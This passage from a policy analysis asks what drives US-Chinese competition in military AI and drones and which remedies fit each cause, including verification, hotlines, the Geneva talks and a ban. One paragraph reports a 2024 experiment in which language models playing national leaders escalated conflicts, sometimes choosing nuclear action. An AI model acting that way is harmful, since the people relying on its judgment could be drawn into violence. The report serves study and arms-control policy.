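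American and allied designs also appear to have influenced Chinese ones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes two earlier Chinese wingman drones as clear imitations of the Kratos Valkyrie, an American drone that first flew in 2019, and Boeing's Ghost Bat, developed in Australia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* reports apparent copies of both at the parade, alongside new designs. Some of what alarmed Washington was thus a Chinese response to American and allied drones. This fits Evangelista's finding that the United States usually moved first in the Cold War. It does not show that China was frightened, since an air force may copy a design simply because it is good.

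A parade is also poor evidence of a lead. Spectators can see that a drone exists, but not how many China has, whether it flies well or how much of the flying its software does. A Soviet air display misled American officials in 1955. Meserole had hoped that showing new weapons in public would reduce uncertainty, but the Chinese parade seems to have given pessimists support for their view.

Fear that rivals will make decisions faster could also drive automation, a pressure that Scharre compares with high-speed trading. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do if its rivals used machines that decided faster than people, "even if they're bad". Scharre therefore prefers the term "security dilemma" to "arms race". The logic is sound, but the evidence is thin. Two American officials told Frenkel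 and colleagues that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions. They may be right, but their own government is asking for money to do something similar.

### What civilian technology explains

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who also likens AI to electricity, argued in 2018 that its military spread would depend on who led its development. If companies lead, many armies can buy versions of the same product, and no state keeps a large advantage for long. If the most useful applications are purely military, they will spread more slowly. Companies have led so far. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies change armies slowly and in many places at once, and that the armies that benefit most belong to countries whose civilian industries have absorbed the technology thoroughly.

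Ding and Dafoe's argument supports technology push, since armies adapt to what civilians have made. But it also undermines the case for rushing, because a state that buys ten thousand AI-enabled drones this year gains less than one that spends twenty years training engineers. Governments that accepted this argument would compete mainly in education and industry.

American procurement shows the influence of civilian software. The Air Force bought its drone wingmen and the software that flies them separately so that it can update the software easily, according to GovCon Wire. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said in April 2026 that the department had put the drone money in the special bill partly because the technology was changing quickly and it wanted freedom over when to spend. General Steven Whitney, who presented the request with him, said the Pentagon would not buy one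 design and then procure it forever, as Breaking Defense reported. The pace of technology has therefore determined how the Pentagon buys, at least for drones, but not how many it decides it needs.

Strict determinism predicts that states without serious enemies will also buy autonomous weapons once they can afford them. According to Defense Mirror's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China's V-Day Parade*, Russia, India and Australia have drone wingman programs, as do the United States and China. Frenkel and colleagues report that France, Germany, Britain and Poland are also rearming, but attribute this to doubts about the Trump administration's commitment to NATO. Nearly every country on either list has a rival or a security concern, so the pattern seems to fit Dafoe's version of determinism, in which competition spreads the technology, better than the strict version. A good test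 would be a rich, safe country with a competent industry and no rivals, but reporting on arms races seldom covers such countries.

### Ukraine

The security dilemma leads governments to arm in peacetime because they cannot be sure what their rivals intend. Ukraine has had no doubt about Russia's intentions since Russian troops marched on Kyiv in February 2022. Whatever part the dilemma played in the origins of the war, it does not explain why Ukrainians now want drones that steer themselves.

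Radio jamming is one driver of competition in military AI. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio while watching its video feed. A jammer near the target cuts this link in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it. Software that locks on to the image of a vehicle can guide the drone the rest of the way without the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

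The other reason is a shortage of soldiers, serious enough that Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024. A higher hit rate eases the shortage because each crew can hit more targets in the same time. On Bondar's figures, if 15 per cent of drones hit, a crew needs nearly seven for each hit, which takes more than three hours at half an hour a flight. If 75 per cent hit, the same crew needs about 40 minutes.

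Engineers offered several solutions to radio jamming, and armies chose among them according to what the front most lacked at the time, so technology did not dictate the choice. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukrainian units soon did too. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, and the method requires no AI. But the cable adds weight and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight, so the method does not help an army short of people. Ukraine has used both fibre-optic cables and AI guidance.

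The war comes closer than anything in peacetime to the selection that Dafoe describes. A unit whose drones fail loses men and ground within days, and its neighbours copy whoever is doing better. The war also resembles York's contest between the designers of missiles and of missile defences, except that here the competing designers work for opposing sides.

Other governments are watching smaller wars, which Kempkey and colleagues think will probably speed up competition in military AI by showing what works and spreading it. The same researchers describe an exchange of knowledge already under way among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked about the record drone request, General Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. If the United States and China are both learning from Ukraine, their spending on drones will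 rise together even if neither is reacting to the other.

The kinds of drone being bought are a better clue to what drives the competition than the totals. In December 2025 the Pentagon started a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. These drones suit a front line like Ukraine's. A jet drone that can keep up with a fighter across the Pacific has much more to do with China than with Ukraine. Both count as "military AI", but they probably have different causes.

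### The habit of superiority, and firms that build first

American forces have tried to beat larger armies with better technology since the early Cold War. In the 1950s they relied on nuclear weapons to offset Soviet numbers, and from the 1970s they relied on stealth and precision weapons. Jeppe Jacobsen and Tobias Liebetrau see the vision of a battlefield connected by AI as part of this long attachment to technological superiority. In 2014 the Pentagon began a "third offset" centred on autonomy, with Robert Work as its chief advocate, three years before China published its national plan to lead the world in AI. Worry about Chinese and Russian missiles prompted the effort, but the decision to respond with smarter machines, rather than more ships or fewer commitments, owed a lot to habit.

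Hegseth named Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, after the battle of 1415, in which the outnumbered English defeated the French with what he called a new technology, the longbow. But English archers had already won with the longbow at Crécy in 1346, and Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that a weapon can decide wars by itself.

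In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme aimed openly at China, to field huge numbers of cheap drones. According to Defense One (2026), it was struggling by 2025 because Congress disliked its slow progress and it had no permanent institutional home or steady funding. Late that year the Pentagon folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. China had not become less threatening, so fear alone was not enough to sustain the programme.

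Replicator's successors are getting the organisational home it lacked. The memo of 30 November 2026 that Vincent obtained told the armed services to expect instructions within days on career fields for robotics. It set a deadline of 7 January for choosing a commander and said that the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law. It describes the command's mission as integrating the forces with industry, building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and it mentions no rival. Once officers have careers in robotics, they will defend robotics whether or not China slows down, much as the "guidance mafia" defended inertial guidance.

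Kurth's "follow-on" imperative applies to firms whose old orders are running out, but Anduril, a start-up, built its factory on its investors' expectations before it had any production order. The plant cost about $1 billion and should bring 4,000 jobs to the area, according to Defense News. Its line can make up to 150 Fury drones a year, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. In 2024 the Air Force expected to order just over 100 in the first batch over five years, which the factory could build in under nine months at full speed, and General Atomics has a contract too. Anduril therefore needs the Air Force or foreign customers to want far more drones. However, a country that expected to lose many drones in a war would also want spare capacity, and the Senate committee complained about the limits of American defence industry.

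Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, told Frenkel and colleagues that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI arms as a deterrent. He may believe this, but he would have a commercial reason to say it even if he didn't.

Bureaucratic deadlines can rush a weapon's development as much as competition with a rival can. Scharre worries that a supposed AI arms race will make militaries skimp on testing, and cites the V-22 Osprey aircraft as a warning. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. But the developers were not racing a rival to build it, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

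Congress's handling of the $54.6 billion for drones is the main evidence against a simple institutional account. If the Pentagon, its contractors and the districts with factories all wanted the money, they should have had a better chance of getting it. The Senate committee did not doubt the threat, and its report opens with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it still differed from the Pentagon by $50 billion. It objected to paying for lasting needs with one-off sums, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the last such sum almost a year after receiving it.

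A better test of MacKenzie's argument may come soon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the special funding, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the cheap drones. MacKenzie's work suggests that the Air Force would resist giving up crewed fighters.

### Does talk of a race produce one?

People who wanted to stop AI weapons helped to popularise the idea of an AI arms race, which American defence officials later used to argue for moving faster. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". In 2018 Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under-secretary, called for more spending on AI and said that there might be an arms race, but that the United States was not yet in it.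 By 2020 Will Roper, who ran Air Force procurement, was warning that the United States could fall behind in a digital arms race with China.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI policy, concludes in a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction" that the story of a China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A paper he wrote with three colleagues in April 2026 treats technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think some people who describe such a race believe what they say and others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which they compare with earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated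 foreign dangers.

Lupovici's spiral requires speakers, an audience that accepts unusual measures, and a rival that responds to those measures. There is good evidence of speakers. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI as capable as a human expert. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

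It is harder to judge whether the audience, here the US government, believes it is in a race. The Trump administration cites the danger of falling behind when it argues against regulating AI, and its 2025 action plan has "Winning the race" in its title. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, for instance by allowing exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions. A government convinced that it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to sell such chips to its opponent. Perhaps Nvidia's lobbying prevailed over that of the hawks, in which case the interests that promote talk of a race do not all want the same policy.

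The last step, in which China responds to American talk, has the least support. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. They could not cite any Chinese programme that began because of it, and such a programme would be hard to recognise from outside.

Unlike competition over superintelligence, competition in military AI is not driven by the United States alone. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Xi said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. According to American officials, China is developing systems in which dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States does.

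Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Frenkel and colleagues that China had proposed international frameworks for governing military AI and had called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" towards it. Such statements are easy to make, and a government would make them whether it sincerely wanted limits or wanted to slow its rival down. They therefore give an American official who already doubted China no reason to doubt it less. The same applies to Chinese officials hearing American assurances.

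### Racing to superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Some strategists expect it to produce weapons, or to find an enemy's missile submarines and so remove the enemy's means of retaliation. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's efforts. The argument matters to the security dilemma because it concerns how badly a state would fare if it alone held back.

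Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race. They do not see the secrecy and control over technology that surrounded the early nuclear competition, and Chinese leaders are not obviously talking or acting as if they meant to get there first, "at any rate in public". They also cite a report from October 2025 that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. The Chinese government publishes so little of what it decides that its public silence is weak evidence of its intentions, though still better evidence than the American speeches, which are not evidence about China.

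They also think a race would be self-defeating, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. In the stag hunt, when attack has the advantage, a state should refrain only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. Suppose any race carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that leaves every state with a payoff of −100, including one that stayed out. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, but racing alone falls from 3 to −7.3, racing together from 2 to −8.2 and refraining alone from −2 to −11.8. The threshold drops to about 24 per cent, so the shared danger makes restraint much easier, even between states that trust each other very little.

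The result depends on what officials believe. If they think the risk is imaginary, the threshold goes back to 80 per cent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might know the risk and race anyway, as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communist rule. If an official thinks losing to the rival would be as bad as losing control of AI, so that refraining alone is worth −100, the threshold is about 89 per cent despite the shared danger.

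Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AI's dangers are a reason for the United States to race, because a healthy lead would give it time to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would neither attack nor catch up, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They say the current administration has shown little interest in safety. Their objection seems right, but governments have often raced despite good arguments against racing.

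### What the archives would have to show

Public evidence suggests that the United States wants drones that can fight across the Pacific because it fears China. American habits and firms explain much of the drones' form and timing, and the war in Ukraine explains most of the sudden demand for cheap ones. Civilian software made all of these drones possible. Some fairly ordinary discoveries would overturn this ranking of causes.

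One difficulty is measuring the spending. Frenkel and colleagues report that governments keep many of the budgets secret and that the American total is hard to track because it is spread across many programmes. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 348 separate places. An analyst comparing years would have to locate the money again in each budget, and there is no comparable list for China. Any claim that both states are speeding up abnormally therefore relies on a guess about Chinese spending.

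Evidence about decisions matters more than totals, but it is lacking for China. Nobody outside the country has sources on the officials who approved its drone wingmen that compare with Evangelista's Soviet sources. The drones shown on parade would look the same whatever the reason for approving them. If those officials discussed the American Valkyrie and what it could do to Chinese air defences, China was reacting to the United States. If they mostly discussed how to use a growing drone industry, technology drove the decision. If a design institute was looking for its next project, an institutional account would be enough.

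Some of the American evidence would be easier to get, since Congress could ask for it. A Pentagon letter dated after the parade and asking Anduril to start production early would suggest that the parade helped bring production forward by three months. A company schedule from the summer of 2025 that already had production starting in March would rule out the parade as the cause.

The end of the war in Ukraine will also help show what drives orders for these weapons. If countries far from the front order fewer small drones but continue to order uncrewed wingmen, that will suggest that orders for the two had different causes. If orders for both keep rising under a new justification, that will suggest that the people who build the weapons drive demand more than the adversaries the weapons were meant to fight.

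## What each account implies for limiting AI-enabled weapons

Different causes of an arms race call for different remedies, but governments negotiating limits on AI-enabled weapons have to choose a remedy before archives can show why their rivals are building them.

### Remedies for each cause

If fear drives the build-up, a state can reassure its rival or make itself less vulnerable. In the stag hunt, when attack has the advantage, a state should refrain only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. Reassurance makes the rival more confident that the state will refrain, while defences lower the state's own threshold. If good defences against drones raised the payoff from refraining while the rival arms from −2 to 0, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent, even if the state trusted its rival no more than before.

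By this reasoning, the Pentagon's budget request for shooting down drones should worry China less than its request for drones, although air defences can also cover an advancing army. A state can also reassure a rival by buying weapons whose limits are visible, such as guns fixed to a ship's deck or drones with too little range to reach the rival, which is much easier than reassuring it with a promise about software.

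A strict determinist thinks development will not stop, and so would write rules on how armies use the weapons. In Dafoe's version, competition spreads technology, so joint limits could work, but a state that abstains alone will lose ground. A joint limit does much more if it starts early. In the earlier example of a hundred states that all dislike autonomous weapons, owning them multiplied a state's chances by 1.5 in each round, and the number of owners rose from 10 to about 86 in ten rounds. Suppose the states agree to penalise owners, perhaps by refusing to sell them chips, and this cuts the multiplier to 0.9. If they start at once, the number of owners falls from 10 to about 4 in ten rounds. If they wait until there are 86 owners, the same penalty still leaves about 69 after ten rounds. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International,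 Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also urged governments to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

If insecurity is constructed, the remedy is to check warnings before acting on them. The agency in the earlier example gains 10 when its audience accepts a warning and loses 20 when the warning proves false. If outsiders discover only one false warning in four, the expected loss from a false warning is 5, so the agency gains by warning regardless of what it believes. Auditors with no stake in the budget could make it face the full loss of 20 by comparing old forecasts with what the rival actually built. Penalties should not be too severe, though, because an agency that expected to lose 100 for a false alarm would keep quiet unless it was 90 per cent sure, and would suppress some true warnings. Officials could also talk less about a race, which requires no spending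 but is hard to enforce.

If institutions drive the build-up, the useful rules are domestic ones on procurement, testing and oversight. Before funding a programme, a legislature could require its supporters to state in writing which foreign weapon it is meant to counter and what would make it unnecessary. It could also assign testing to an office that does not have to meet the buyer's deadlines. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 aim to preserve human accountability and human skills as AI spreads through the US armed forces. Congress has not passed either, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

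In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give a reason to test AI advisers as well as drones. They describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Because those models are now old, the experiment is better evidence that newer models need testing than of how newer models would behave.

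All of these remedies could fail against a revisionist state. On the deterrence view, such a state will exploit restraint, so its rivals should match its weapons and accept only limits that they can verify or would willingly keep even if no one else did. Landmines provide some recent support for this view. Most of the world joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave it.

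Ukraine's position is harder to explain on the deterrence view. Although Russia had invaded it, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites *The Guardian*. Perhaps Ukraine thinks a rule binding Russia would be worth accepting limits on its own weapons. It may also have expected Russia to block the protocol, in which case it gave up nothing by supporting it.

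### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

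The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their five-yearly review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then suggested spending five years on optional guidelines. The delegates announced a compromise at 4.30 on Saturday morning, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

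Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

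A determinist would approve of these talks for focusing mainly on how armies use the weapons, but would think them too slow, because armies are already buying small drones in bulk. The talks also do little to reassure a frightened government, since a state can support them and keep building the weapons. They could still be useful if the experts agree on what "autonomous" and "human control" mean, because rivals cannot judge whether a promise has been kept until they agree on what was promised.

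States that want a treaty could write one without the consensus rule. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for talks open to all its members. In that resolution, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), governments acknowledged "the risk of an emerging arms race". In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations. Supporters of the mine treaty took this route in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind the states least involved in the competition, and on Dafoe's theory the pressure on the others would change little.

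### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement together before.

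Donald Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). How much the agreement restricts depends largely on what counts as "major". Most people would not call a drone killing two soldiers in a trench a major action, but they might if ten thousand such drones were used in a day.

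Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that they are not arms control, because they come with no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, a measure of the same kind, in 1963, and both continued to add missiles for years afterward.

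The understandings reveal little about either government's intentions, because neither gave anything up. Presumably neither leader wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, so each would have kept that promise even if the other had not made it. For the same reason, this is one of the few limits that supporters of deterrence can accept. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal to extend the 2024 statement to other nuclear powers and to work out how to verify compliance. According to the proposal, France and Britain had already made similar statements.

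Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed more specific steps in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026. Sisson would have the United States and China reserve for humans the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

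A hotline helps only if someone answers it. Suppose China finds an American AI agent inside a military network and puts the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at 20 per cent. Suppose also that Washington would call to say it was an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. If Washington calls, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls only to about 14 per cent. If it does not call, the chance rises to 50 per cent. An unused hotline can therefore be more alarming than having none. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, said nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has chosen a response, which may take days.

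Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to make their own companies report serious AI incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think such narrow cooperation does not depend on trust, because both countries would suffer if an AI-enabled cyberattack spread through shared software (*The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

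According to the theory that talk creates threats, the language around these agreements undermines them. Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead," in the same interview in which he announced the Shenzhen understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Bessent said that human control of weapons had nothing to do with competition, but officials in Beijing can hear both the agreement and the talk of staying ahead.

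The two governments are also organised differently. AI is a formal responsibility of the arms control department in China's foreign ministry, so some Chinese officials' jobs include negotiating about it. The US government spreads responsibility for AI across several agencies, while its new Autonomous Warfare Command is about to give officers careers in drones. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance suggests that these differences matter, though the Chinese department may have no say over the people who build weapons.

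### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of safeguards for a single project to build human-level AI, points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones.

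Two drones can have the same camera, chip, motor and explosive even if only one needs an operator's approval before it dives at a target. An inspector allowed to read the code could record a digital fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and check later that the approved version was still there. But a technician could load different software an hour after the inspector left. The code that recognises targets is also likely to be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting such networks are not yet good enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector who learns how a drone recognises a tank also learns how to hide one, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone".

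Most of the verification methods that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 are for large-scale AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 7 megawatts. The 10,000-chip estimate comes from one analysis, which did not establish the smallest site that could be detected. Researchers have also paid little attention to how a state might hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either should do on finding a violation.

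*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes methods that aim to identify the models, code and data a developer used inside a large site, so that inspectors can test them. Whistleblowers could help. Governments might use these methods to enforce a limit on large models built for military purposes. But the study acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task. A team that trained a drone's guidance software on eight H100s would need less than 6 kilowatts for the chips, about as much as a large electric cooker, which is too little for satellites to detect.

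Some researchers would build the checks into the chips, so that the hardware could report a forbidden computation or refuse to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes this as possible in principle but perhaps several years away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories, which could be ready in two to four years if governments were willing to reveal what their factories make. Inspectors might find a factory that makes a known kind of weapon, but they would struggle to look for a kind of weapon that nobody had yet imagined.

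*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses older treaties as models. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and states declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These precedents are encouraging for limits on giant data centres, but much less so for limits on small drones, which a workshop can assemble and reprogram.

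Enforcing rules on use requires evidence about individual strikes. In 2013 the arms control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each strike, including the operator's command, and protect it with codes that would reveal any later change. An investigator could then ask for the record of a disputed strike. This would catch an army that altered its records, but not one that recorded a false command at the time or left the recorder out of some of its drones.

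### A ban on weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under the ban on targeting people, an army could still have a drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own, within limits, but not one that finds and attacks soldiers.

Such a ban would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other. They worry mainly about aircraft, missiles and ships, and the drone wingmen that alarmed the Pentagon in 2025 are not built to hunt people. The ban would also forbid some clearly defensive weapons, such as a fixed gun that fires at anyone who crosses a border. Civilians, soldiers on foot, and governments that fear armed groups would gain the most. The UN human rights office has warned that criminals and armed groups could increasingly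 obtain these weapons unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could make firms less willing to sell them finished weapons.

Almost any state with modern drones could cheat on the ban. Software that recognises people is already common in security cameras and rescue drones, so an army could convert a legal anti-tank drone by changing its software. A secret stock of converted drones would be nearly impossible to find. Large-scale use would be easier to spot, because the enemy could recover and examine wrecked drones. Observers could also look for drones that chase soldiers through heavy radio jamming without a fibre-optic cable, since software must be steering them. But whether such a strike broke the ban would depend on whether an operator had picked out the soldier before the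 link failed, which nobody outside the unit would have witnessed.

A strict determinist expects a ban on autonomous weapons to fail, and the war in Ukraine supports this view, since both armies would gain from weapons that need fewer pilots. Supporters of a ban can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used the lasers widely. Armies could give up those lasers easily because they had other ways to do the same work, but a weapon that finds infantry by itself would be much more tempting. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) reported that Chinese and American scholars both feared that combat would become too fast for people to control. If they are right, requiring a person to approve attacks will put an army at a greater disadvantage each year.

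Campaigners for the ban also present autonomous weapons as a threat. "Killer robots" is a frightening phrase, and a rule against machines that hunt people is easier for the public to understand than one about degrees of human control. This may help create a taboo. But a government could also accuse its rival of breaking the ban, as Russia did with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the accusation would be hard to disprove. A defence minister who wanted autonomous weapons could then use it to justify asking for them.

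The most likely opponents of the ban are makers of small attack drones, the army units that rely on them, and the offices set up to buy them in bulk. Air forces and makers of drone wingmen would lose little and might not oppose it unless they thought it would lead to wider limits. Some officers could support the ban, since their own soldiers would be among the targets of these weapons.

Those who put deterrence first mainly ask what happens after a violation. States could copy the Geneva Protocol and promise only not to use the weapons first. Each could then keep a stock for retaliation, which might deter a revisionist rival better than a ban would. But they would all keep developing the weapons, training troops to use them and watching each other do so.

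### Where the remedies agree and conflict

Some steps make sense whatever the cause of the competition. Others would help under one account and do harm under another.

| Step | Supported by | Opposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before purchase | All the accounts | Deterrence, if testing causes long delays |
| A working hotline for AI incidents | Security dilemma, constructed insecurity, deterrence | None, though it would not slow the build-up |
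| Joint rules on use | Security dilemma, determinism | Deterrence, if nobody can detect violations |
| Restraint by one state alone | Institutions, and the security dilemma if the rival is only frightened | Dafoe's determinism, deterrence |
| Showing one's own weapons in public | Security dilemma, if the rival is mainly uncertain, and deterrence | Constructed insecurity, institutions |
| Publicising a rival's programmes | Deterrence | Constructed insecurity, institutions |

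Independent testing has the widest support, and a government can introduce it without a rival's agreement. It should reduce accidents that the other side might mistake for attacks, and it makes it harder for contractors to sell weapons that do not work. Supporters of deterrence also want weapons that work, but they will object if testing delays the army's weapons while a rival's drones are already in service.

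The accounts disagree more about unilateral restraint. Dafoe's theory counts against it, but if the United States usually moves first and its rival copies it, as Evangelista found for the Cold War, American restraint could reduce arms on both sides. Chinese drones that resemble American and allied ones are some evidence that this pattern continues, but hardly enough to justify putting American air power at risk.

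The accounts conflict most over whether to publicise a rival's weapons programmes. The deterrence view favours publicity because voters will not pay for defence against a danger they have not heard about. Someone who thinks threats are constructed would expect publicity to worsen the arms race, and MacKenzie's readers would ask which armed service had supplied the figures. The security dilemma implies no general rule. Accurate news can calm a government, as the satellite photographs of 1961 should have done, but alarming news about a rival that is frightened rather than aggressive pushes both sides towards arming.

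A government could publish its findings with its evidence and doubts, as the State Department partly does for biological weapons. For military AI, the findings should come from an office that does not buy weapons, because the American services' forecasts of Soviet missiles in 1960 closely matched their budget interests. Such an office would still depend on intelligence agencies for much of its evidence, and they might not let it publish the parts outsiders would need to check.
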